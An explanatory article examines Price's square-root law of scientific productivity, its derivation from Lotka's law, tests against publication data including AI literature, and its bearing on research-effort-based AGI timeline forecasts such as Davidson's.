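# Price's square-root law and the growth of quality-weighted research effort in AI

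## What does Price's square-root law say, and why does it bear on AI forecasts?

Price's square-root law is the hypothesis that about √N of a field's N authors produce half of its publications. In a field of 25 authors and 100 papers, five authors would write 50 papers, an average of ten each, and the other twenty would write the remaining 50, an average of two and a half each. The core of a field is the smallest group of authors who together produce half of its output. Under Price's law, the core grows with the field but makes up a shrinking share of its authors, falling from one in five when there are 25 to one in a hundred when there are 10,000 and one in a thousand when there are a million.

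The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed the law in the 1960s, based on publication counts. It matters for artificial intelligence because the AI research workforce grew very fast after 2012, and some forecasters use the amount of research done to estimate when AI will reach a given level. If a few people do most of the important work, and their number rises more slowly than the workforce, then ten times as many researchers produce much less than ten times as much effective research. That argument needs both conditions, but Price's law in its usual form covers only the first.

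The size of the core also depends on what counts as one field. The law gives a single field of 10,000 authors a core of 100. If the same authors are divided into 100 specialties of 100 each, every specialty has a core of ten, for a total of 1,000 core authors. "AI research" could reasonably mean one field or many.

### Price and the measurement of science

Price was a historian of science at Yale. Writers usually trace the law to his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), which began as lectures at Brookhaven National Laboratory in June 1962. He wanted to study science roughly as a physicist studies a gas, through its total volume and the spread of speeds among its molecules, without following any one molecule. He counted scientists, journals and articles back to the seventeenth century and found that all of them had grown exponentially, doubling every 10 to 15 years. Such growth cannot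 continue forever. The New York Review of Books summarized his argument in June 1963: at the rate of the time, the United States would have two scientists for every man, woman and child within a century.

Counting scientists doesn't measure their quality, so Price drew on two earlier authors. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, had tried to estimate how many people in British society reached various degrees of eminence, and Price borrowed this idea to ask how many scientists reach each level of quality. Alfred Lotka had counted papers per author and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², a pattern now known as Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Price measured a scientist's "solidness" by the logarithm of his lifetime total of papers, so going from one paper to two adds as much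 solidness as going from 100 to 200.

The word "law" somewhat overstates the rule's standing. Merton and Garfield, who honour Price as the father of scientometrics (the quantitative study of science), remark in their foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* (1986), the enlarged edition of the book, that he liked to speak of "laws" where others would have spoken of hypotheses or empirical generalisations. Glänzel and Schubert, in *Price distribution* (1985), say that Price conjectured the square-root law. The rule was not entirely new either. Rousseau (2002), in *Price and Rousseau*, a note to a mailing list for bibliometricians, points out that it is sometimes named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had proposed it in *The Social Contract* for the size of a governing elite.

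### The concentration claim and the growth claim

Price made two claims involving a square root. One is about concentration. It is Price's law as stated above, which describes shares of output at one moment. The other is about growth, and says that the number of good scientists rises more slowly than the total number of scientists.

Price (1965) wrote in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* that typically "about half of the published literature is produced by about the square root" of all journals or authors. In his examples, about 175 journals would carry half the literature in a world with 30,000 journals, and 1,000 scientists would write half in a country with a million publishing scientists. He thought the same 1,000 probably accounted for 70–80% of the important content, since any tendency for prolific authors to do better work would increase their share. He based the square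 root on two unpublished Yale papers from 1964, Donald Beaver's on journals and John Britton's on the productivity of scientists, but offered no data for the 70–80%.

He added a rule that the number of authors must double to account for each further 10% or so of the literature beyond the core. In the country with a million scientists, 2,000 would write 60% and 4,000 would write 70%. The rule can only be roughly right, and only near the core, because after five doublings 32,000 authors would have written 100% of the literature and the other 968,000 would have written nothing.

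In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Price changed his 1965 wording to say that the top √P of P authors write *at least* half of the papers, and he now based this claim on Lotka's distribution. The change affects which results would contradict the law, since a field whose top √P authors write 70% of the papers satisfies the 1976 wording but not the 1965 wording.

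The growth claim has a strong and a weak form. The New York reviewer of 1963 reported the strong form, that the number of good scientists "increases only as the square root of the total number of scientists." *Little science, big science revisited* (Cole and Meyer, 1985) attributes to Price only the weak form, that the number of "high quality" scientists grows more slowly than the number of scientists in general. That paper studied American physicists and reached the opposite conclusion.

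The New York Review of Books gives doubling times of 10 to 15 years for science as a whole and 20 years for very good science, which show how far apart the two forms can be. When one quantity grows as a power of another, the power equals the ratio of their doubling times. If the total number of scientists doubles every 10 years and the number of good ones every 20, the power is 10/20, or 1/2, which is the square root. If the total doubles every 15 years instead, the power is 15/20, or 3/4, and the number of good scientists lags much less.

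Price concluded from the strong form that a country would need nine times as many scientists to triple the number of good ones. He also held that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists, so the country would need 81 times as much money. The United States was already spending about 2% of its gross national product on research and development, so the bill would exceed everything the country produced. In 1965 Price conjectured that the stature of a field's "hard core" literature might grow even more slowly, as the logarithm of the number of authors. When a field grows from 100 authors to 10,000, the square root of the number of authors rises tenfold, while the logarithm doubles.

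The concentration claim is about a field's core, which is defined by rank and so exists however weak the field's work is, while the growth claim is about the number of good scientists, meaning those above a fixed standard. The two are easy to confuse because they can give the same numbers. Suppose a field grows from 100 authors to 10,000. Under the concentration claim, its core grows from 10 people to 100. If the field started with 10 good scientists, their number also grows from 10 to 100 under the strong growth claim.

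Either claim can therefore be true while the other is false. Suppose the enlarged field has 1,000 researchers who meet the standard that 10 met before. The number of strong researchers has then grown in proportion to the workforce, so the growth claim is false, but the concentration claim is still true if the 100 most prolific authors write half of the papers. Now suppose only 100 researchers meet that standard, and each publishes no more papers than their colleagues. The growth claim is then true and the concentration claim is false.

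A list of authors and papers from a single year is enough to check concentration, but checking growth requires applying the same standard of quality to a field at different sizes. The core's half is a share and doesn't determine the total number of papers, so 100 people may write half of a thousand papers or half of a million.

### Headcount, researcher-years and quality-weighted effort

Headcount, N, is the number of people contributing to a field in a given period, and it depends heavily on the length of that period. Price and Gürsey showed this in *Studies in Scientometrics I: Transience and Continuance in Scientific Authorship* (1975). They took one short alphabetical slice of names from the worldwide author indexes for 1964 to 1970 and noted who published in which years. The slice held 96 authors in 1964 and 187 in 1970, but 506 different people over all seven years. Of those 506, 281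 appeared in only one year and 19 appeared in all seven. About a quarter of the authors in any one year had not published before in the period and did not publish again. A headcount based on authorship therefore mixes career researchers with people who take part only briefly.

A researcher-year is one person doing research for one year, so someone who works in a field for six months adds half a researcher-year, and someone who stays for a decade adds ten. The measure does not adjust for ability, experience or the importance of the problem.

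Quality-weighted effort makes that correction by multiplying each researcher-year by a measure of how much that researcher contributes, then adding up the results. Suppose ten people work for one year, and nine contribute one unit each while the tenth contributes ten. They put in ten researcher-years and 19 units of quality-weighted effort. If ten newcomers join who contribute half a unit each, researcher-years double to 20, but quality-weighted effort rises only 26%, to 24 units. If the newcomers had instead been as good a mix as the original ten, quality-weighted effort would have doubled too. The weights also depend on the measure chosen, since the same people can rank differently by papers, citations and expert judgement.

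Quality-weighted effort grows as N^β, where N is headcount and β is the growth exponent. A hundredfold rise in headcount multiplies effort by 100 if β = 1, by about 32 if β = 3/4, and by 10 if β = 1/2. People who invoke Price's law to argue that a growing field gets less and less from each new recruit usually have an exponent of 1/2 in mind. That exponent corresponds to the strong form of the growth claim if we also assume that strong researchers supply nearly all of the effort that counts and that each contributes about as much as before.

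### Researcher-years in Davidson's forecast

The value of β makes a practical difference in Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson defined AGI as programs able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He deliberately set aside how AI works and how close it might be to AGI. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much time, labour and computation had gone into AI since 1956, and that AGI had not yet arrived.

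Davidson's method treats research as a series of trials, each of which might have produced AGI and did not. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance of something that has never happened. After n failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Applied to AI with one trial per year, it would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year, which Davidson rejected as far too high. He chose a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on the record of other ambitious technologies. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n). There had been 65 failed years by the end of 2020, so the chance was 1 in 365 for 2021, 1 in 366 for 2022, and so on. Over the sixteen years to the end of 2036, these chances add up to about 4%.

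Davidson also ran the calculation with trials defined by research labour instead of years. Each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years ever devoted to AI. The research group Epoch AI put this increase at 1% in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), its illustrated guide to Davidson's report. Davidson used percentages rather than absolute amounts because he did not know even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI would take. With a 1% step, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000.

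When each researcher-year counts as a trial, trials accumulate faster as the field grows. Based on recent data, Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036. This gave a central probability of AGI by 2036 of 8%, twice the 4% he got using calendar years. Other choices for the first-trial probability gave 2% to 15% using researcher-years and 1% to 9% using calendar years, so the starting assumption mattered more than the unit of effort. His overall estimate was also about 8%, but it came from a weighted mixture of several such calculations.

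The doubling from 4% to 8% comes from the growth of the workforce, and β determines how much that growth counts. If total researcher-years rise by 11% a year, they go through between ten and eleven successive 1% increases each year. But if progress towards AGI depends on quality-weighted effort, and that effort grows as the square root of headcount (β = 0.5), 11% growth in researchers produces about 5.4% growth in effort, or only about five 1% increases a year. Any β below 1 means that fewer of Davidson's trials take place each year than a count of researchers would suggest, while β = 1 leaves the number unchanged.

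## When does the law follow from the way output is spread among authors?

Price's law follows from Lotka's law if the Lotka exponent is 2 and the most productive author writes about as many papers as the field has authors. The second condition can hold in a field of 100 people but not in one of 100,000. If the exponent is larger than 2, or if nobody can write more than some fixed number of papers, the core of a large field is a fixed percentage of its authors, so it grows as fast as the field does.

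### Lotka's count of 1926

In the general form of Lotka's law, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n^α, where α is the Lotka exponent. This relation is a power law. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf’s law*, lists the sizes of cities, earthquakes, solar flares and personal fortunes as other apparent examples.

The inverse-square law is the case α = 2, in which about 61% of all authors write one paper, 15% write two and 7% write three. People often confuse these percentages with the size of each group relative to the group with one paper. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, divide 1,000 authors into 600 with one paper, 250 with two, 111 with three and 63 with four, but these four groups alone total 1,024. Coile, in *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, thought that some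 investigators had misread the law and so wrongly concluded that it applied to the humanities and to map librarianship.

Lotka took his main data from the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a journal that summarizes chemical research. He counted the entries under every name beginning with A or B, and credited a joint paper only to its senior author. This gave him 6,891 chemists with 22,934 entries, an average of 3.3 each. Of these, 3,991 (58%) had a single entry. He made a second count from Felix Auerbach's tables of the history of physics up to 1900, which listed 1,325 physicists and 3,398 contributions. Auerbach included only outstanding work, so Lotka hoped this count would reflect quality as well as volume.

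To find the exponent, Lotka plotted the percentage of authors against the number of papers on logarithmic scales, where a power law appears as a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line gave α = 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. Bensman and Smolinsky repeated the calculation and got the same exponents to three decimal places.

They also found that Lotka had left out his most productive authors when he fitted the line. He stopped at 30 entries for the chemists, although the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346, and at 17 for the physicists, although the highest count was 48. Lotka reasoned that too few people were beyond those points to give steady numbers. The chemists he left out accounted for 17% of all the entries. Bensman and Smolinsky contrast this with Newman's advice to keep such data, because many distributions follow a power law only at the high end.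 The omission is a particular problem for Price's law, which is about the authors Lotka dropped.

### From an exponent of 2 to a square root

The derivation is simplest with a slightly modified inverse-square law, in which N/(n(n + 1)) of a field's N authors write exactly n papers. Half of the authors then write one paper, a sixth write two and a twelfth write three. For large n, the number of authors falls off as 1/n², as it does in Lotka's law.

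The number of authors with *at least* n papers is the sum of these terms from n upwards, which is N/n. So N/2 authors have at least two papers, and N/3 have at least three. This means the k-th most productive author has about N/k papers. The first has N papers, the second has N/2, and the last has one.

The total number of papers is therefore N × H(N), where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. The top √N authors write N × H(√N) of them, so their share is H(√N)/H(N). This is about 56% for 100 authors, 53% for 10,000 and 52% for a million.

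The share is close to half because H(N) is approximately the natural logarithm of N plus 0.577, and the logarithm of √N is half the logarithm of N. Because the 0.577 appears in both sums, the share stays a little above half at any size. The smallest group that writes half the papers is about three-quarters of √N, or 75 people in a field of 10,000.

*Elitismo na literatura sobre a produtividade dos autores* (Urbizagástegui Alvarado, 2009) quotes an example of this kind that Price gave in 1963, in which the most prolific of 100 authors has 100 papers. Price attributed half of the papers to the top ten authors, a quarter to the top two, and another quarter to those who had written only one or two. The N/k ranking gives 56%, 29% and 21%, so his round numbers are roughly right.

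The same reasoning works for shares other than half. If N is large, the top r of N authors write a share of about log r / log N. Price used this formula in 1976 to estimate the coverage of the Science Citation Index, which drew on 1,573 journals out of perhaps 26,000 in 1966. If those were the highest-ranked journals, they would contain 72% of the citable papers (log 1,573 / log 26,000).

The formula also corrects Price's 1965 rule that each doubling of the number of authors adds about 10% of the literature. A doubling adds log 2 / log N, which is 10% in a field of 1,000 authors but only 5% in a field of a million. In the larger field, the 1,000 most prolific authors write half the literature, and it takes about ten doublings to include everyone else. Ten doublings at 5% add the other half, whereas at 10% the papers would run out after five.

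### The condition on the most productive author

In the N/k ranking, the most productive author writes N papers. In a field of 100 authors, that is 100 papers, a plausible total for a career. In a field of a million authors, it is a million papers, or 55 a day for fifty years. Price gave the world record as 3,904 papers, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell.

Suppose nobody can write more than 100 papers, and the ranking is otherwise unchanged. In a field of 10,000, the top 100 authors now write 100 papers each instead of between 100 and 10,000. The table compares the results with and without this limit.

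| Authors | Most papers by one author | Share of the top √N | Size of the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 56% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 53% | 75 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 52% | 749 |
| 10,000 | 100 (limit) | 18% | 608 (6.1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 100 (limit) | 1.8% | about 60,700 (6.1%) |

With the limit, the core is about 6% of the authors at both sizes, so when the field grows a hundredfold, the core also grows a hundredfold, not tenfold as Price's law predicts.

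If a field has N authors and each can write at most M papers, with N much larger than M, the N/M authors at the limit write M papers each, or N in total. Everyone below them writes about N × ln M papers, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the whole field writes N(1 + ln M). The top fraction p of authors, if it includes everyone at the limit, writes N(1 + ln(pM)). Setting this equal to half the total gives p = 0.61/√M, so the core's share of authors depends on the square root of the limit on individual output and not on the size of the field. The core is 6.1% of authors if the limit is 100 papers and 1.9% if it is 1,000.

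A fixed limit on an author's output may be too strict, because a larger field has more chances of containing somebody exceptionally prolific. Egghe and Rousseau (1986), in *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law*, kept the Lotka exponent at exactly 2 and considered two extremes for how the top author's output might rise with the number of authors, N. If it rises in proportion to N, the core is about √N, as Price said. If it rises only as √N, the core is about N^0.75, which for a million authors is roughly 32,000 instead of 1,000. An exponent of 2 is therefore compatible with a core that grows as N^0.5, as N^0.75 or in proportion to N, depending on how the top author's output changes with N.

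Lotka's own data show how much the condition matters. His list has 6,891 chemists, so the top √N is 83 people. The chemists with more than 30 entries had 3,818 altogether, and there were at least 12 of them, since nobody had more than 346. Even if the other 71 people in the top 83 had 30 entries each, the group would have only 5,948 entries, or 26% of the total. The same calculation gives the top 36 physicists at most 26% of the contributions. Both lists have an exponent close to 2, and in both the top √N authors fall far short of half.

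### Exponents other than 2

For a general exponent α, the number of authors with at least n papers falls as 1/n^(α−1), so the k-th most prolific of N authors writes about (N/k)^(1/(α−1)) papers. If α is greater than 2, summing these counts gives the top fraction p of authors a share of roughly p^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the output. The core produces half the output, so its fraction of authors is p = (1/2)^((α−1)/(α−2)).

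At α = 2.5 the power is 3, so one-eighth of authors produce half of the output. At α = 3 the power is 2, so one-quarter of authors produce half. N does not appear in the formula, so these fractions are the same for a large field of any size. But the share of output produced by the top √N authors shrinks as the field grows. At α = 3, the top 100 authors out of 10,000 write about 9% of the papers, and the top 1,000 out of a million write about 3%.

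The formula becomes unreliable when α is slightly above 2, because it overstates the output of the top few authors. Adding up the papers author by author at α = 2.1 gives the top √N a share of 51% in a field of 100, 42% in a field of 10,000 and 36% in a field of a million. A test of the law on a specialty of 100 people could therefore find that it held almost exactly, although it would fail for the same exponent in a large field.

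Exponents below 2 produce more concentration than Price's law, but they require even more output from the top author. At Lotka's measured exponent of 1.888, the most productive of 6,891 chemists would need about 21,000 entries, nearly as many as all the chemists had in total.

The exponent α can also vary within a field, depending on the period studied. *The Dependence of Lotka's Law on the Selection of Time Periods*, a study of publications in mathematical logic from 1874 to 1990, found that α is larger when the period covers only part of many authors' careers. Rapid growth of a field can strengthen this effect. When the study compared only authors who had been active for the same number of years, the Lotka pattern disappeared, so much of the apparent concentration in that field came from mixing long careers with short ones.

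### Cumulative advantage

In 1976 Price proposed a mechanism that would produce the inverse-square pattern. He called it cumulative advantage, meaning that each success makes another more likely. In his model, every author starts with one paper and an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. The author draws a ball from the urn. If it is red, the author writes another paper, puts the ball back with an extra red one, and draws again. If it is black, the author stops.

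An author with n papers has an n/(n+1) chance of writing another, which is 1/2 after one paper, 2/3 after two, and 9/10 after nine. Half of the authors therefore reach two papers. Two-thirds of that half, or a third of all authors, reach three, and a quarter of all authors reach four. In general, N/n authors reach n papers, which is the N/k ranking again, with a top author who writes about N papers.

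Price contrasted this with the older urn scheme of the mathematician George Pólya, in which a failure makes further failure more likely. Price thought it wrong to penalize authors like this, because nobody records a failure to publish as an event. He also derived the same distribution without urns, by assuming that new authors keep entering a field and that each new paper is more likely to come from someone who already has many.

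All the urns start out identical, and compounding luck alone leaves one author with a single paper and another with a thousand. The model therefore produces a small core in a field where everyone has the same ability. Even if Price's concentration claim is true, it doesn't show that the core consists of better scientists.

In Price's general urn model, the number of authors with n papers falls as 1/n^(m+2) when n is large, where m is a parameter. The game with one red ball and one black ball is the limiting case m = 0, which gives an exponent of 2. Starting each urn with one red ball and two black ones gives m = 1 and an exponent of 3.

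With that one extra black ball, the core no longer grows as the square root of the number of authors. Two-thirds of authors now write one paper, a sixth write two, and a sixth write three or more. In a large field the average is two papers per author, so 600 authors write 1,200 papers. The 400 authors with one paper and the 100 with two write half of these, and the other 100 authors write the other half. The core is therefore one-sixth of the authors, however large the field.

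The two versions are hard to tell apart using only data on authors with few papers. With m = 1, there are four times as many authors with one paper as with two, and ten times as many as with three. Under Lotka's inverse-square law, these ratios are four and nine. Lotka's fit to the less productive authors therefore cannot establish that the most productive ones follow an inverse-square law too.

Price recognized this and warned that it was misleading to identify Lotka's law with the m = 0 case. He thought that real authors fitted an m of about 0.7 to 1. One reason was that, for a million authors, m = 1 predicts a maximum of 1,000 papers by one author and m = 0.7 predicts 3,400, which is close to Cockerell's record of 3,904. Another was that perhaps two-thirds of all authors publish briefly and then leave, as m = 1 would predict.

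This undermines Price's derivation of the law in the same paper, because the derivation uses m = 0. With m between 0.7 and 1, the core of a large field is about 12% to 17% of its authors and grows in proportion to headcount.

From his work with Gürsey, Price also concluded that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how long they keep publishing. If that is right, a count of researcher-years already captures part of the difference between the core and everyone else.

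### Distributions that satisfy the law exactly

The N/k ranking is known as Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who found it in the frequencies of words. It satisfies Price's law only approximately, giving shares of 56%, 53% and 52% rather than exactly half. Egghe and Rousseau worked out which distribution of output would satisfy the law exactly. They used a general form of the law, in which the top N^x authors write a fraction x of the papers for every x between 0 and 1. The usual law is the case x = 1/2. In a field of 10,000 authors, the general form also requires the top ten to write a quarter of the papers and the top 1,000 to write three-quarters.

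They proved that the general form holds exactly if and only if the combined output of the top r authors equals A × log r for every r, where A is a constant. If output follows this formula, the general form holds because log(N^x) = x log N. Conversely, any rank r can be written as N^x with x = log r / log N, so if the general form holds, the top r authors write a fraction log r / log N of the papers.

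Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, the formula assigns no papers to the most productive author, which contradicts the ranking. A real list of authors can therefore approach the general form but cannot satisfy it at every rank. Zipf's law comes close because its running total is proportional to log r + 0.577, and the 0.577 matters less as the field grows.

*An exact calculation of Price's law for the law of Lotka* (Egghe, 1987) relates the top authors' share of output to the average number of papers per author. That average can be used to check whether the N/k ranking is plausible for a field, because the ranking has an average of H(N). Under that ranking, Lotka's 6,891 chemists would average 9.4 entries each, but he counted an average of 3.3.

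Glänzel and Schubert had started from the narrower requirement that √N authors produce half of the output. In *Price distribution*, they stated the law exactly in terms of probabilities, defined a distribution that satisfies it, and compared that distribution with those of Lotka and Zipf. They found no empirical support for it as a description of how many papers authors write.

Many other distributions meet this narrower requirement, including some that look nothing like a power law. Suppose that 100 authors in a field of 10,000 write 99 papers each, and the other 9,900 write one each. Each group writes 9,900 papers, so the top √N authors, here 100, produce exactly half of the total. Price's law holds in this field, but Lotka's law fails because nobody has between two and 98 papers.

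After a dispute over the square-root law, Price and the other participants wrote a joint paper, *Lotka's Law: A Problem in Its Interpretation and Application* (1976), with Paul Allison as first author. According to Urbizagástegui Alvarado, they concluded that Price's law does not necessarily depend on Lotka's law being valid, and that only empirical evidence can decide whether Price's law holds.

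## Do publication and citation records fit the law?

Publication records do not fit Price's law. In the data sets described here, the √N most productive authors wrote well under half of the papers, so it took many more than √N authors to produce half. Citations are more concentrated than papers and come closer to the law, but in the best citation data they are still less concentrated than it predicts.

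Nicholls tested the law on 50 data sets in *Price's square root law* (1988) and found that the core was much larger than √N in all of them. Most other studies report a Lotka exponent, or the output of authors above some threshold, rather than the share produced by the top √N authors. Four of them, and Lotka's count of chemists, still give enough detail to estimate or bound that share.

*Knowledge Mapping of Enterprise Network Research in China* covers a small field of management research. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* covers research from 2010 to 2025 on remote medical consultations. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, counted artificial intelligence papers from 2008 to 2017. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously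 Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, used everything published from 1996 to 2011 in Scopus, a database covering all fields.

The table counts each name on a paper as one authorship, so a paper with four authors has four authorships. The last column uses a more generous rule, which credits the top √N authors with the whole of any paper that at least one of them worked on.

| Data set | Authors (N) | √N | Top √N authors' share of authorships | Papers with at least one of them |
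|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise networks in China | 968 | 31 | at most 13% | at most 26% |
| Lotka's chemists | 6,891 | 83 | 12–26% (senior authors only) | unknown |
| Online consultation | 14,660 | 121 | at most 8% | under 24% |
| Artificial intelligence | 23,460 | 153 | 4–5% | at most 17% |
| All fields (Scopus) | 15,153,100 | 3,893 | 2–6% | at most 20% |

The limits follow from the published summaries. In the Chinese study, for example, 20 authors had four or more papers each, for a total of 125 authorships. The next 11 authors had at most three each, so the top 31 had at most 158 authorships. The other 937 authors had at least 1,065, because 809 of them wrote one paper and the rest wrote two or more. The top 31 therefore had at most 13% of all authorships (158 of 1,223).

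### The 1% of scientists who publish every year

Ioannidis and colleagues found that only 150,608 of 15.2 million authors, about 1%, published something in every year of a 16-year period. This group wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of the 25.8 million publications studied, and 87.1% of the 3,190 publications with more than 1,000 citations.

These figures don't support Price's law, because the group is 39 times as large as √N. The group also gets full credit for a paper that one member wrote with nine other people. Its members averaged 122.7 publications each and everyone else averaged 4.9, so the group's share of authorships is about 20%.

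To have half of the authorships, the top 3,893 authors would each need about 11,800, or two a day for 16 years. Only 3,269 authors published at least ten papers every year. A rough estimate from the study's percentiles is that about 5% of the authors, or some 700,000 people, had half of the authorships.

Errors in matching papers to authors could distort such counts. Merging two people with the same name creates one author who seems unusually prolific, while splitting one person's papers between several records adds authors who seem to have published very little. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 of the authors who had published every year and found that each was a single person. Of 20 other authors they checked, 13 were single people with no other papers, two had papers under other records, and five had names too common to tell.

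Correcting errors of this kind would not make the records fit the law. If splitting had doubled the number of authors, the true √N would be about 2,750, and each of those people would need even more papers for the law to hold.

### Credit for joint papers

Suppose the head of a laboratory publishes ten papers, each with four junior colleagues who publish nothing else. Full credit gives each author one credit per paper, so the head has 10 of the 50 credits, or 20%. Fractional credit gives each author a fifth of a credit per paper, so the head has two of the ten credits, also 20%. If the head is the senior author on every paper, Lotka's senior-author rule gives the head credit for all ten and leaves the 40 colleagues out of the author count.

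Full and fractional credit agree in this example because all the papers have five authors. They differ when prolific authors work in larger or smaller teams than other authors. If prolific authors tend to work in larger teams, fractional credit lowers their share.

Lotka wrote in a footnote, which Bensman and Smolinsky discuss, that the most prolific authors perhaps needed separate treatment, because under his counting rule their totals were not the work of one person. Emil Abderhalden's 346 entries, for example, included work by his co-authors. The 12–26% share for Lotka's chemists therefore partly reflects the output of whole teams.

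The choice of rule matters more in fields where most papers have several authors. The AI papers that Ahmad and colleagues counted had about 3.3 authors on average, and only 17% had a single author.

### Tests that do not count √N authors

Many recent studies use a different method to test whether a field fits Price's law. They set a threshold of 0.749 × √n_max papers, where n_max is the number of papers by the most prolific author. Everyone at or above the threshold counts as a core author, and the field passes if these authors wrote half of the papers.

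The threshold comes from Lotka's inverse-square law, under which the number of authors with n papers falls as 1/n² and the total number of papers they write falls as 1/n. The running total of 1/n reaches half of its final value at about 0.749 × √n_max, so authors above that point write half of the papers. The method thus assumes an exponent of 2 and doesn't test whether the number of core authors is close to √N.

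This can make publication records appear to fit the law when they don't. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Nurses' Job Satisfaction From 2004 to 2023* set the threshold at two papers and found 3,124 core authors with 63.1% of the publications, which it described as exceeding Price's standard. But 3,124 is the square root of almost ten million, far more people than could have written on the subject. The threshold was also too low, because it was calculated from a maximum of six papers by one author. The article credits one author with 46, which would have raised the threshold to five.

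*A bibliometric and visual analysis of colorectal cancer liver metastasis research* stated the law correctly but identified 869 core authors out of 44,435, about four times the square root of the total. *Dispersion and Disparity*, a study of research on climate communication, reported that the law failed because its 16 core authors wrote only 5.7% of the papers. This is not a proper test of the law either, because 16 may be fewer than the square root of the number of authors.

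### Price's own data on authors

Price and Gürsey's study of short-lived and continuing authors also appears to support the idea of a small, productive core. They estimated that about 20% of the continuing authors publish every year, and that this group "will probably produce more than half the total output."

The rest of their data suggest a smaller share. Out of every 100 authors who publish in a given year, 22 appear only in that year and average 1.1 authorships. Another 20 are in the group that always publishes, and average about four. The remaining 58 average about two. The 20 most regular authors therefore have about 80 of roughly 220 authorships, or 36%. Even if one author in five had half the authorships, they would be much less concentrated than Price's law predicts for any large field.

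Price and Gürsey also wrote that authors' productivity follows "Price's Law," but they meant a different formula, in which the number of authors with at least n authorships is proportional to 1/(n(n + 15)). For small n this is close to Lotka's law, but for large n it falls much faster, like a distribution with a Lotka exponent of 3. According to the formula, 53% of authors have one authorship, and the 8.7% with eight or more have half of all authorships. The 8.7% figure is the same for a field of any size, so the core would be about 870 people out of 10,000, compared with 100 under the square-root law. They referred readers to *Little Science, Big Science* for a full account of the formula.

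### Single journals and whole fields

The measured concentration depends on how much of each author's work the data include. In *Patterns of Productivity in the Finance Literature*, Chung and Cox (1990) found that a Lotka exponent of 2 fitted authors in a large collection of finance journals very well. When they analyzed each journal separately, the exponent ranged from 1.95 to 3.26. In a companion study, *Patterns of Research Output and Author Concentration in the Economics Literature*, Cox and Chung (1991) found an exponent of 1.84 for the combined economics journals and between 2.04 and 3.11 for single journals.

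An economist with one paper in each of five journals has five papers in the combined data but only one in each journal's own data. Counting one journal at a time therefore misses much of the output of prolific authors. The finance study also found more concentration in top-rated journals than in others.

Computer science shows the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 1979 study that found a best-fitting exponent of 3 for the field. They also cite a reply from the same year, which argued that the inverse-square law holds if the data come from a large collection of journals.

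An exponent of 2 or less in the combined data is favourable to Price's law but does not establish it, as Lotka's chemists show.

Nicholls found cores larger than √N, which means that output was less concentrated than Price's law predicts. Chung and Cox's finance study found that the combined journals followed the inverse-square law, while single journals mostly had higher exponents, which mean less concentration. Some summaries cite both studies as evidence that output is more skewed than the law predicts, but neither supports that conclusion. A minority of authors do write a large part of the literature, but Price's law is a much stronger claim.

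Price's law cannot hold exactly both for two similar fields and for the two combined, because the core it predicts depends on what counts as one field. The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) contrasts the law with the rule that 20% of authors write 80% of the papers, which would still hold for the combined field.

### The AI literature

Ahmad and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "artificial intelligence" and found 9,734 papers from 2008 to 2017. Of the 23,460 authors they counted, 18,995 (81%) had written one paper, 2,826 had written two and 860 had written three. The last row of their table lists 65 authors with ten papers, but it almost certainly includes everyone with ten or more, since only 26 authors had nine.

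They fitted a Lotka exponent of 2.84 to these numbers. In a distribution with that exponent, authors with a single paper have about 55% of all authorships, and the core is about 26% of the authors. The actual data are even less concentrated. Authors with a single paper had 60% of the authorships and the other 4,465 authors had 40%, so the core consists of those 4,465 plus about 3,100 single-paper authors. The total is about 7,600 people, which is a third of all authors and 50 times √N.

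The top 153 authors averaged about 11 papers each. They would have needed almost 200 each in ten years to match the combined output of everyone else.

The study's conclusions are less reliable than its table of authors. According to its abstract, the inverse-square law holds, but its statistical test rejects that law. The test measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative shares of authors, and the study's limit for an acceptable fit is 0.0185. The gap is 0.0073 for an exponent of 2.84 but 0.2018 for an exponent of 2, which is more than ten times the limit. The second gap is so large mainly because an exponent of 2 predicts that 61% of authors have one paper.

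The study has other errors. It gives the gap for an exponent of 2 as 0.2018 in one place and 0.1314 in another. It calculates the acceptable limit by dividing its own fitted exponent, 2.84, by √23,460. The standard constant for this test is 1.63, which would make the limit 0.0106. It also attributes the papers to 31,803 scientists, but that is the number of authorships, which counts a person with five papers five times.

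The exponent may be too low, because the regression treats everyone in the last row as having exactly ten papers. Repeating the calculation without that row gives an exponent of 3.03.

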